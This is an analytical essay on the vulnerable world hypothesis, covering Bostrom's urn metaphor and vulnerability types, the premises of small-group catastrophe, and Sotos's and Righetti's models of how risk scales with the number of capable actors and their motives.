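# How Small Groups Could Cause Catastrophe in a World of Many Independent Actors

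## The argument and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if people keep inventing things, they will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first becomes far better at policing and governing itself. This could happen, for example, if technology let a handful of people, or even one person, do harm on a scale that only large states can manage now. Because the world has a great many independent actors, its survival would then depend on none of them ever causing such harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), and later writers on the subject mostly use his terms.

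### Easy nukes and the urn

Bostrom starts with the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in his newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on the atomic nucleus, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed and went for a walk, during which he thought of the chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and very expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have followed if nuclear explosions had been easy to make, and anyone could set one off by running a current from a battery through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

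In this other history, Szilard sees the danger at once and wants to keep his discovery secret. He cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he reached President Roosevelt, as the real Szilard did with Einstein's help, and the government banned nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why. Some would work out the reason, and some of those would talk. Spies and careless employees would carry the idea abroad, where other scientists would soon discover it anyway. The government could try to remove the materials instead, but civilization needs metal, and pieces of glass would remain scattered around for years after a ban. Bostrom expects that people would destroy many cities, some out of nihilism or revenge, some in the course of extortion, and some just to see what happens.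 In his optimistic ending, society survives without glass or electricity and under constant police surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb, but the knowledge survives and could be used again once people relearn how to make sheet glass.

Nuclear bombs are hard to build, but not because anyone planned it that way. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that a kilotonne of explosive yield is a little over four trillion joules, and that this much electricity would cost about $50,000. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, so energy was not what made the bomb expensive. Most groups can't build one because they can't get the fissile material. This is partly why only nine states have nuclear weapons and no private group is known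 to have ever had one.

Bostrom generalizes from this case by comparing invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful technology policy.

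### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's claim is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits" what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and describes it by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group on their territory to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states or protects what they hold in common, especially when vital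 security interests are at stake. Third, the world's many people and states have a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many act from ordinary self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. No event in history has been quite that large. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a long criticism of Bostrom on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the nearest cases, including the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of humanity. States or empires caused every case on that list, so a small group that crossed the threshold would do more harm than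 any of them did, with far fewer people.

The threshold for catastrophe lies well short of extinction. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but sets it aside because he wants to know when the dangers of the present order would outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. A person who dislikes surveillance or values national sovereignty might change their mind well before the danger reached human extinction.

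The hypothesis is also less gloomy than it sounds, because Bostrom allows that a period of vulnerability can end. In the easy-nukes story, it begins when somebody finds the simple recipe and ends if a later technology makes it affordable to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. A civilization could also stabilize itself while the recipe still existed by changing whichever feature of the default condition made the recipe so dangerous. Bostrom uses "technology" to include scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organizing people as well as devices, so a protective "technology" might be an institution.

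Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Ordinary evidence will not easily support a stronger claim. Nielsen observes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. The long run of good draws from the urn does not refute it either. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* states that statistics cannot decide the question until someone draws a black ball or empties the urn.

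Life's long survival on Earth is some evidence against easy catastrophes, because if a simple arrangement of ordinary matter could wreck the world, chance would presumably have produced it in the last few billion years. Nielsen grants this argument some force, but replies that chance has tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements, whereas someone who understands the physics can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each under a thin coat of oxide. Fire would be unknown there, and the idea of it would seem absurd, until somebody learned enough chemistry to start one, and then it might burn across the whole surface. The example illustrates how a black ball could be within a civilization's reach for its entire history without anyone having reason to suspect it. However, Nielsen has made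 only rough checks of the chemistry, and an imaginary planet is no evidence about the Earth.

### Who does the damage

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who causes the devastation and why. His model for a Type-1 vulnerability is the easy-nukes case. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, actors in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. A technology can be harder to use and still qualify if a single incident would be more destructive.

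He illustrates the trade-off with three imaginary technologies. If anyone could make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons, the world might not be. Most cities would probably survive, though a well-funded terrorist organization would become much more dangerous. But if the same five people and year of work could produce a biological agent that kills billions from a single point of release, the world would be vulnerable, because one success would be enough to cause catastrophe.

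Reaching the threshold by deaths alone would take about 1,200 incidents that each killed a million people, or one release that killed 1.2 billion. Bostrom supposes that if hydrogen bombs were easy to make, hundreds of different people would each destroy a city. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to, so if enough people are able, the expected number who do it becomes large. He does not suppose that a single person could bring down civilization this way, since that person would still have to build hundreds of bombs and get them into hundreds of cities without being caught.

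For the biological version, he predicts that civilization would probably fall within a few years. His evidence is that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them. This is evidence of motive, but it has no bearing on whether five semi-skilled people will ever be able to make such an agent in a year.

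Bostrom's definition attributes Type-1 devastation to the apocalyptic residual, but the bombers in his story include extortionists and the idly curious, few of whom would want civilization to end. At one end of the trade-off, where each incident is moderate in size, many separate crimes by people who wanted much less can add up to devastation. Devastation depends on one group only at the other end, where a single incident is enormous. An estimate of how many people want the world destroyed would therefore measure the danger only at that end.

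The remaining types could lead to devastation even if everyone had ordinary motives. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Two nuclear rivals would be in this position if either could expect to escape retaliation by striking first. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. This would be the case if the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is. In a Type-0 vulnerability, people discover and use a technology in good faith but accidentally cause devastation because it carries a hidden risk.

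Small-group harm differs from global warming, which is a problem because nearly everyone wants to drive. No single driver could cause or prevent global warming, and it would not be a problem if only one person in a million drove a car. With easy nukes, hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but the danger is that so many people could. A tax that makes most people drive less helps with global warming, but a tax would not stop someone who is willing to die trying to destroy a city.

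### Three meanings of "multipolar"

People often call a world of many independent actors multipolar, but scholars of international relations use the word more narrowly, to classify worlds by their number of great powers. According to the Munich Security Conference (2025), a yearly forum on security policy, a unipolar system has one great power, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has more than two, usually at least four or five. The Conference also reports that scholars disagree about which kind of system exists today, and some still hold that the United States is the only superpower.

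Gauging the danger from small groups requires counting capable actors rather than great powers. A capable actor is any person, group, firm or state that has, or could get, everything needed to cause the harm in question. In the easy-nukes story, the number of capable actors rises from zero to many millions, while the great powers of the 1930s stay the same. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2006) tried to cover both numbers with the word "hyper-polar", which describes a world in which large powers exist alongside numerous smaller ones, many of them not states, that limit what any large power can do.

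Connection is a third quantity, and it can vary independently of the other two. A world could have many capable actors who hardly deal with one another, or a few who are closely tied. In *The resilience of the multirelational structure of geopolitical treaties*, Sacco, Arenas and De Domenico (2022) analysed the global network of treaties to find which countries had the greatest potential to disrupt it. Apart from Germany and France, these were mostly medium-small countries and micro-states, a result the study links to colonial history and offshore tax havens. The finding shows that an actor can have a disruptive position in a network without being a major power, though it does not show where a physical catastrophe would spread, because the study covers treaties rather than trade routes, flights or infections.

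*The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019), a theoretical treatment of power among agents of different sizes, defines a power vacuum as a situation in which the agents are roughly equal in size and have few and incoherent relationships. It argues that random violence becomes more likely there because nobody is strong enough to punish aggressors and so deter the next one. This is a deduction from a model, and it assumes aggressors who mind being punished. It therefore gives a reason to expect more ordinary violence in a world without great powers, but much less reason to think that the return of a great power would restrain the apocalyptic residual.

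The most useful sense of "multipolar" for this argument is a looser one, in which several or many independent actors hold power and none can overrule all the others. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) remarks that human civilization has always been multipolar, meaning that no single actor has ever been able to do as it liked with confident impunity against the united opposition of everyone else. Even the years after the Cold War were multipolar in this sense, because other nations and corporations could still check the United States.

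If Bales is right that the world has always been multipolar, multipolarity alone cannot create a new danger. A large number of capable actors would be new, as would connections that carry harm from one part of the world to another. Multipolarity also differs from the semi-anarchic default condition. It bears on the second of the features Bostrom lists, the weakness of global governance. A single world government that could not see what its citizens did in private would end multipolarity but remain exposed to every Type-1 vulnerability.

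### The small-kills-all problem

The small-kills-all problem is the possibility that one person or a small group could kill everyone, or nearly everyone. It is at the extreme end of Bostrom's Type-1 range, where a single incident is enough to cause devastation, and it involves far more deaths than his threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population. The argument that the problem is real depends on four premises.

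1. **The means spread.** The knowledge, materials and skill needed to start a catastrophe come within reach of many actors.
2. **Some actors use them.** At least one of the capable actors starts the catastrophe, on purpose or by mistake.
3. **Local acts spread.** Harm that begins in one place reaches most of the world.
4. **Defence and policing fail.** Nobody stops the act beforehand, and nobody contains the harm in time afterwards.

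All four premises must hold for the same technology at the same time. A homemade bomb of a few kilotons might satisfy the first two but fail the third, because an explosion does not reproduce. A computer worm may reach every continent within hours without killing anyone, so it spreads but does not cause the kind of harm in question. This is why Bostrom's third imaginary technology is a disease. A contagious agent satisfies the third premise by spreading on its own, so the people who release it need no further organization, transport or luck.

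The second premise includes accidents, so it is wider than Bostrom's definition of Type-1, which mentions only people who cause destruction deliberately. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory by accident can harm the people it infects just as badly as one released on purpose. The risk of accidents also grows differently from the risk of malice as the number of capable actors increases, because any of them could have an accident, while most will never want a catastrophe.

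The fourth premise requires two failures, so preventing either one is enough to block the conclusion. Police might arrest the group during its year of work. If they miss it, a vaccine might still arrive early enough to keep deaths far below the threshold. The argument therefore does not lead directly to surveillance, and a person could accept the first three premises and conclude that the money should go to public health.

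Together, the small-kills-all premises establish that a small group *could* kill nearly everyone. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis makes the stronger claim that devastation becomes *extremely likely*. For that to follow, the opportunity has to recur over enough years, or among enough capable actors, to make even a rare event almost certain. A danger that lasted six months before somebody found the antidote would satisfy the premises but might well pass without incident.

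### Earlier versions

Nielsen says that many authors discussed this idea before Bostrom, but that Bostrom's 2019 paper is the first in-depth analysis that he knows of. Nielsen had been writing about "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap and immensely destructive procedures that governments could hardly control, and he did most of that work before he read Bostrom.

Six years earlier, Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote with unusual bluntness in *Strategic Terrorism* (2013) that a handful of people, perhaps even one, already had the ability to kill millions or billions. He was thinking chiefly of stateless groups, against which he believed the threat of retaliation to be nearly useless. He also saw that phones and the internet help attackers before any attack takes place, by letting a few dangerous people scattered around the world find one another, raise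 money and organize as only a wealthy state once could. Myhrvold was describing the present, whereas Bostrom's claim is about some future draw from the urn. If Myhrvold was right, the first premise has held since at least 2013. Nobody has carried out such an attack in the thirteen years since, which suggests either that the means were harder to use than he thought or that very few people who could use them wished to, though the absence of an attack doesn't by itself show which.

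Other writers focused more on the general direction of technology than on any single catastrophe. In *The Future of Violence*, Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum discuss a blackmailer who infects the computers of women and girls in other countries with spying software. The real blackmailer lived in California and went to prison for six years, but he might have escaped if he had lived in a state with neither the will nor the means to pursue him. The political scientist Daniel Deudney coined the word "omniviolence" for a condition in which this ability to harm many people from far away extends to killing. Phil Torres's Nautilus essay *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019) links the term to the ratio of killers to killed, which Torres says is falling. His example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined three people sending ten million small armed drones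 into New York. If a tenth of the drones found a target, they would kill a million people.

That would be by far the worst terrorist attack in history, but it would still fall short of Bostrom's threshold by a factor of more than a thousand. Drones do not replicate themselves, so somebody has to make and pay for each one, and a factory producing ten million of them would be easy to notice. Omniviolence is therefore good support for the first premise but adds no support for the third. Torres also makes Bostrom sound more decided than he is by reporting him as arguing that universal surveillance is the *only* defence. Bostrom lists four possible responses, including restricting technology and strengthening global governance, and says that his analysis would have to be weighed against other considerations before it could settle any policy.

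### Does the argument need an urn?

Several critics think Bostrom's argument relies too heavily on the image of the urn. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, accepts it for thought experiments but finds it very crude as a model of the real world. Engineers develop and test each technology by building on neighbouring ones, not by drawing blindly, so the space of possible technologies has a structure that people could study in advance, much as players of strategy games consult a "tech tree" to see which discoveries lead to others. Ćirković compares Bostrom to a driver who knows nothing about engines and concludes that his broken-down car is beyond repair, when a mechanic with a rough mental map of the parts would find the repair routine.

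Ćirković therefore argues that the premise "technological development continues" is ambiguous, so the hypothesis does not strictly follow even if Bostrom's other conditions hold. Bostrom treats invention itself as anarchic, but the three features of the default condition all matter only after somebody has invented the dangerous technology. Ćirković thinks it would make more sense to find the black balls while they are still in the urn and leave them there.

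*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* disputes the assumption that draws from the urn are random and independent. If they were, no invention could make another safer, but cheap vaccines or better protective equipment would make an engineered disease much less dangerous. The essay also argues that nearly every black ball probably has an antidote somewhere in the urn, because harmless inventions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If so, people should draw faster and in greater numbers to reach the antidotes sooner.

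Much of the reply is already in Bostrom's paper. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, which allows for foresight, and he replaces the single hand in the urn with a crowd of scuffling prospectors. He also describes vulnerabilities that open and close, which allows one technology to disarm another. With these refinements, the argument hardly needs the urn, and Nielsen restates the question without it. He argues that a technology's destructive power depends on what else exists around it, as fire is less of a threat where there are fire brigades and fire-resistant materials. He therefore asks whether civilization is likely to pass through some *combination* of technologies in which catastrophe is almost inevitable. This version requires only a period when the means of destruction are available and protection against them is not, so it does not depend on randomness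 or independence.

The word "continues" in the premise is ambiguous. It could mean that people will eventually invent everything they can. Every possible defence would then be invented along with every possible weapon, and the danger would lie in the order in which they arrive. The large number of harmless inventions is little comfort, because it does not show that any of them counters a given weapon, and Bostrom notes that there may be no protective technology to find against nuclear weapons. "Continues" could also mean that invention goes on as unguided as it is today. A world that guided invention would then fall outside the hypothesis, and Ćirković would have found a way out that Bostrom underrates.

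But guidance has to bind everybody. If one country leaves a branch of the tree alone and another explores it, both are exposed to whatever is discovered there, and the present international order cannot make every country comply on a matter that affects its security. Ćirković's map could still be very useful for deciding which defences to build first. It would also be dangerous, because if it were accurate enough for governments to see which discoveries to avoid, everyone else could use it to see where to look. Those who drew it up would face Szilard's choice between keeping quiet and explaining why.

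## How the risk grows with the number of capable actors

As in Bostrom's easy-nukes story, many small chances of disaster can add up to a large one. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) expresses this in a formula that combines how many actors could cause the catastrophe with how likely each one is to do so. John Sotos, a physician then with the California National Guard, wanted to estimate how long civilizations last, on Earth or elsewhere. He counted a civilization as over once it could no longer communicate between the stars. This is a more severe outcome than Bostrom's, but the mathematics works for other outcomes too.

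### The formula

Let E be the number of capable actors, and let P be the probability that any one of them triggers the catastrophe in a given year. One actor gets through a year without doing so with probability 1 − P. If the actors are independent, the probability that all of them get through the year is E such factors multiplied together, or (1 − P)^E. Civilization has to get through every year in turn, so

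probability of surviving y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is the value of y that makes this probability one half. Taking logarithms gives y = ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, and ln 0.5 is about −0.693, so

median survival ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

Suppose 1,000 actors each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The risk to the world is then about one in a thousand each year, and the median survival time is about 693 years. The mean is 1/(E × P), or 1,000 years, where E is the number of actors and P is each actor's annual chance. It is longer than the median because a few worlds last a very long time.

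For a given P, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the exponent E × y, which is the number of actor-years. If P is one in a million, the chance reaches one half after about 693,000 actor-years, which could be 1,000 actors over 693 years or 693,000 actors over one year.

A government would presumably want to act long before the risk reached one half. The cumulative risk reaches 5 per cent in about a thirteenth of the median time and 1 per cent in about a seventieth. In the example, it reaches 1 per cent in ten years. Sotos suggests comparing the 1 per cent time with the time needed to develop a defence. He imagines hospitals worldwide employing perhaps a million people to write custom viruses that treat individual patients' cancers. If all of them could end civilization, keeping the risk below 1 per cent for ten years would require P to be under one in a billion, which he thinks may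 be impossible given human nature.

### What the formula assumes

Multiplying the probabilities together is valid only if the actors are independent. If the 1,000 actors in the example always acted together, they would count as one actor, and the yearly risk would fall from one in a thousand to one in a million. Partial clustering also lowers the yearly risk, though by less, because the same number of attacks is concentrated in fewer years. Assuming independence therefore tends to make the formula's estimate of when the first attack comes too early. Imitation could make later attacks more likely, but this model covers only the first.

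That is because Sotos assumes that a trigger never fails, so the first attack ends civilization and the model stops there. P covers every reason an actor might trigger the catastrophe, from hatred to ineptitude, so it includes accidents. Defences lower E, because an actor whose weapon the world can stop is no longer capable of ending civilization.

He also holds E and P constant, which he admits is unlikely in a real civilization. If E grows by a fixed proportion r each year, the median falls to ln(1 + r × M)/r, where M is the median for constant E. With growth of 2 per cent a year, the median in the example falls from 693 years to about 135.

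The danger could also fade. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent, ten times higher than in the example, but halves every decade. The yearly risks then add up to a finite total, and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is about 87 per cent. Catastrophe is certain in the long run under the formula only because the danger is assumed never to fade. Sotos defends this assumption by supposing that new kinds of attack keep replacing the ones that people have learned to stop. If a million different biological attacks were possible, and each took a year to counter, the danger could last a million years. He acknowledges that this is speculative.

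### Counting the capable

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. In a later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he supposed that each of these 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that would end civilization. Civilization's median survival time would then be 3.8 years.

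He then considered the objection that an attacker would need not only knowledge but also a great deal of money for staff and equipment. He counted the people and families rich enough to pay for such a project at three possible prices. At a billion dollars, he counted 2,755, which gives a median of 251 years. The table applies the same one-in-a-million probability to all of his counts, and the medians for the two larger fortunes come from putting his counts into the formula.

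| What an actor needs | Number of actors | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 24 | about 28,900 years |
| $10 billion | 228 | about 3,040 years |
| $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years |
| Five or more articles on genetic techniques | about 180,000 | 3.8 years |

Changing only the definition of "capable" changes the forecast by a factor of about 7,500, even though the danger from each actor stays the same. A keyword search is therefore not enough to justify the definition.

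Sotos's own rule is that E should include only actors with the "full stack", those who can make or obtain the weapon and deliver enough of it. He applies the rule strictly to nuclear weapons, setting E at about two, for the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the designs are comparatively well known. A list of authors includes people who know something about a technique, and many may have contributed only statistics or patient samples. He concedes that the number who engineer organisms is "certainly far smaller". The list also leaves out skilled technicians who never publish, and anyone working in secret.

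In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2021) said that, as far as anyone knew, no actors had access to credible pandemic-class weapons, but thousands were likely to acquire them in the near future. He was especially worried about research that predicts which natural viruses could cause pandemics, because publishing a successful prediction would show every skilled person which virus to make. *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, forecasts that tens of thousands of skilled individuals will be able to get the necessary information within a decade.

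If Esvelt is right, E can stay at zero for years while the number of trained biologists grows, then jump by thousands when somebody publishes the missing piece of information. Publication counts are a poor guide to when that jump will happen, though they may be a fair guide to its size.

The years since Sotos's search provide a weak test of his highest count. If those 180,000 authors had all been capable since the end of 2015, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the world would have had about a one-in-seven chance of surviving to October 2026. Its survival is some evidence that E or P was lower than he supposed, though one-in-seven outcomes are common.

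### Attacks that fail

If only some attempts succeed, the formula must also include the probability that an attempt succeeds. If one attempt in five succeeds, the yearly risk is a fifth of what it was, and the median in the worked example rises from 693 years to nearly 3,500.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) presents a model, built for the research organization GovAI, of individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Most would-be attackers in the model fail. To estimate the number of capable actors, Righetti starts with people who have the relevant education and enough money. He multiplies their number by the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, then by the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles such as DNA order screening and police detection. The result is about 89,000 capable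 actors worldwide, with a 90 per cent range of 23,000 to 405,000.

The estimate is about half of Sotos's count, but the rest of the model is far less alarming. Righetti assumes that fewer than one capable person in a million would try to make such a virus in a given year, and that a released virus has about a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, which he defines as at least 10,000 deaths. He arrives at a yearly probability of 0.15 per cent, with a range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. In Sotos's formula, 0.15 per cent gives a median wait of about 460 years for an epidemic, rather than for the end of civilization, and the ends of the range give roughly 3,500 and 50 years. Righetti expects such an epidemic to kill about 2.5 million people, and even the top of his range, ten million, is less than 1 per cent of the deaths needed to reach Bostrom's threshold.

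Multiplying the average person's chances of success across a long list of stages can make an attack look much less likely than it is, because the stages may not be independent. If 1 per cent of people could do the laboratory work and 1 per cent could manage the practical side, multiplying the two suggests that one person in 10,000 could do both. But if the same unusually capable people succeed at both, the true figure is one in a hundred. Reviewers of Righetti's draft raised this point, and he adjusted his estimates upwards by judgement to allow for it.

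### Attacks that people survive

Sotos developed his model from an older one in which a single attack does not necessarily destroy a civilization. Joshua Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) argues that every civilization will learn to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry soon after reaching the space age, and will destroy itself when someone designs a pathogen to kill everyone. According to Sotos, Cooper modelled a population of ten billion that grows by 2 per cent a year. Each person has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills, on average, 50 per cent of the population, with a standard deviation of 25 per cent. The mean time to extinction, defined as a population below 4,000, was 8,000 years.

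For most of those 8,000 years, only a few hundred thousand people would be alive. Ten billion people with these probabilities would launch about 1,000 attacks a year. If each attack immediately killed half of those still alive, the population would fall below ten million in about a year. Attacks would then become rarer because fewer people would be left to carry them out. With a few hundred thousand people left, an attack would come every few decades, which is about how long a population growing at 2 per cent a year takes to double. The population would so hover around that level until several attacks in quick succession pushed it below 4,000. Under Sotos's rule that the first attack ends civilization, the same inputs give a median survival of about six hours.

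Most of the gap between six hours and 8,000 years therefore comes from the two models' different definitions of the end. Sotos's six hours is more relevant to Bostrom's question, because the first attack in Cooper's model would on average kill far more than 15 per cent of humanity. But both results depend on the extreme assumption that everyone alive is a capable actor.

Cooper also makes the odd assumption that survivors keep their biotechnology and their inclination to use it as the population collapses. Sotos doesn't model survivors because he ignores what he calls "near miss" events. An attack that killed a few million people would probably change both E and P in his model. Governments might lower E by closing laboratories or restricting materials, and they would have a strong reason to improve their defences. But the attack would also prove that the method worked, and imitators might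 raise P.

How much this matters depends on how often people survive an attack. If people survived nine attacks in ten, the chance of at least one warning before the fatal attack would be 90 per cent, and a forecast that held E and P constant would probably be out of date after the first warning. If almost every attack were fatal, there would be no warning, and Sotos's simplification would introduce little error.

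### When the actors are not alike

Some molecular biologists are presumably more likely than others to start a plague. Sotos shows that these differences have little effect on the formula as long as no actor's yearly probability is above about 0.1. The risk then depends on the sum of the individual probabilities, so an actor who is three times as dangerous as the others counts as three actors.

If one of the 1,000 people in the worked example had a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting each year and the other 999 had none, the average would still be one in a million, and the median survival would fall by only about four months out of 693 years. But arresting that one person would remove the whole risk, whereas if all 1,000 were equally dangerous, each arrest would remove only a thousandth of it. Two worlds with the same forecast could therefore need quite different policies. Catching the would-be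 murderers would still leave the risk of accidents, which is probably spread more evenly.

A single actor can also account for most of the total risk, which the sum alone does not show. When Sotos gave one of his 2,755 billionaires a 15 per cent chance per year of ending civilization, the median survival time fell from 251 years to 4.2. That one person adds as much risk as about 160,000 of the others. In the limiting case, if somebody acquires the skills specifically to end civilization and is certain to use them, the median survival time is zero however harmless everyone else is.

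A tenfold increase in E raises the risk tenfold only if the newcomers are as dangerous, on average, as the existing actors. Righetti assumes they are less dangerous. He puts the rate of attempts at 0.3 a year per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology, but only 0.03 a year per million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. In his scenario where AI systems teach novices laboratory and planning skills, the number of capable actors rises elevenfold but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, even though he also doubles the rate at which novices try.

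### When nobody knows the probability

Differences between actors are distinct from uncertainty about how dangerous actors are in general. Suppose 10,000 capable actors all have the same unknown P, which is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100 million. The world has essentially no chance of lasting a century at the higher value and a 99 per cent chance at the lower, so its overall chance is about 50 per cent.

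Averaging the two values of P before using the formula makes survival look much less likely than it is. The average is about one in 20,000, which gives a chance of survival of about two in ten thousand billion billion. But the average is thousands of times higher than the lower value, which has an even chance of being the true one. The average of the two survival probabilities is higher than the survival probability at the average P because survival is a convex function of P, falling steeply at first and then flattening out near zero.

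Giving P a distribution around a mean shortens survival times when actors differ from one another in known ways, though the effect is usually tiny, as the one-in-a-thousand example shows. When the uncertainty is about a value of P that all actors share, it can lengthen survival times enormously. Sotos is therefore only half right when he writes that a distribution would produce shorter survival times than his model does, so his results are a civilization's best case.

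People can make the same mistake when they extend any yearly forecast over a century. If each year carries an independent 1 per cent risk, the risk over 100 years is about 63 per cent. But a 1 per cent forecast for this year might reflect a one-in-ten chance that the world is in a dangerous state with a yearly risk of 10 per cent, and a nine-in-ten chance that it is in no danger. The risk over the century is then only about 10 per cent. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "exchangeable" models for this reason. In these models the order of the years does not matter, but all the years share an unknown rate, so each year is evidence about the others.

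When P is uncertain, years without a catastrophe are evidence that it is low. In the example with 10,000 actors, the chance of catastrophe in the first year is about 32 per cent. After ten years without one, the higher value of P is almost ruled out, and the chance for the next year is about one in 8,000, although nothing has become safer. Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) shows that this pattern, in which things with longer pasts tend to have longer futures, arises naturally from a constant risk whose size is uncertain. It can even arise when the risk is increasing.

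But a year without a catastrophe is reassuring only if some actors were capable of causing one. If Esvelt was right that there were none in 2021, the preceding centuries of survival provide almost no evidence about P. If the world crossed the threshold tomorrow, we would have to start estimating P from scratch, and the first few years would be the most dangerous.

Uncertainty also undermines Sotos's most ambitious use of his model, as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilizations in a universe with so many stars. With a million actors and a P of one in a billion, median survival is about 700 years, and after 56,000 years only one civilization in 10²⁴ would still be communicating. This result assumes that every civilization has the same E and P. If just one in a million had a yearly risk a thousand times lower, nearly all of those would still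 be communicating after 56,000 years, so the surviving share would be about one in a million instead of one in 10²⁴.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) finds that humanity may well be alone in the observable universe, once the scientific uncertainties are treated properly. The lack of any sign of other civilizations then needs no special explanation, and it is no reason to think that civilizations destroy themselves.

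As long as P is above zero, adding actors makes survival less likely, and ten times as many equally dangerous actors build up the same total risk in a tenth of the time. But estimates of when a catastrophe would happen depend on the value of P, which is uncertain. Sotos's medians range from 3.8 years to almost 29,000 years using a single guess at P, which he doesn't base on any measurement.

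## Who would want to destroy civilization, and whether deterrence stops them

Sotos's P is each capable actor's yearly chance of triggering a catastrophe. Part of it comes from accidents. The rest depends on how many people would cause one on purpose and whether the threat of punishment would stop them.

Bostrom thinks that in a large enough population a few people would always want to destroy civilization, and he expects a first attack to prompt others by making the idea familiar everywhere. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no threat would deter, but he gives no data for this rate. In Righetti's model, fewer than one capable person in a million tries in a given year. That rate counts attempts, while Bostrom's counts people who are willing, and someone willing to push a button tomorrow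 might never finish a project that took five years.

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, also consider it almost certain that at least a handful of people will want to exterminate humanity. However, they think a lone person would find this much harder than a group would, and a group has to share the motive. People join ordinary terrorist groups because of relatives, lovers or a taste for excitement, but few would accept the end of the world for such reasons. The members would need to hold one of the few ideologies that call for exterminating humanity.

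If one person in a million is willing, a would-be leader has to search through about a million people to find each recruit, and anyone who refuses might go to the police. Myhrvold pointed out that the internet shortens the search, but the police can use it too. The number of people needed to build a weapon may therefore matter as much as the number who want to use it.

### The doomsday button

To identify such people, the philosopher Émile Torres, who formerly published as Phil Torres, proposed asking who would deliberately push a "doomsday button" if every citizen had access to one (*Agential Risks*, 2016). To choose human extinction, a person would have to be both suicidal, in the sense of not valuing their own survival, and omnicidal, meaning that they wanted everyone else to die.

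Most political terrorists would not destroy the world even if they could, because they want to change it. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Even suicide bombers usually die so that their own group will survive. After ruling these groups out, Torres identifies four main classes of people who might destroy the world if they could.

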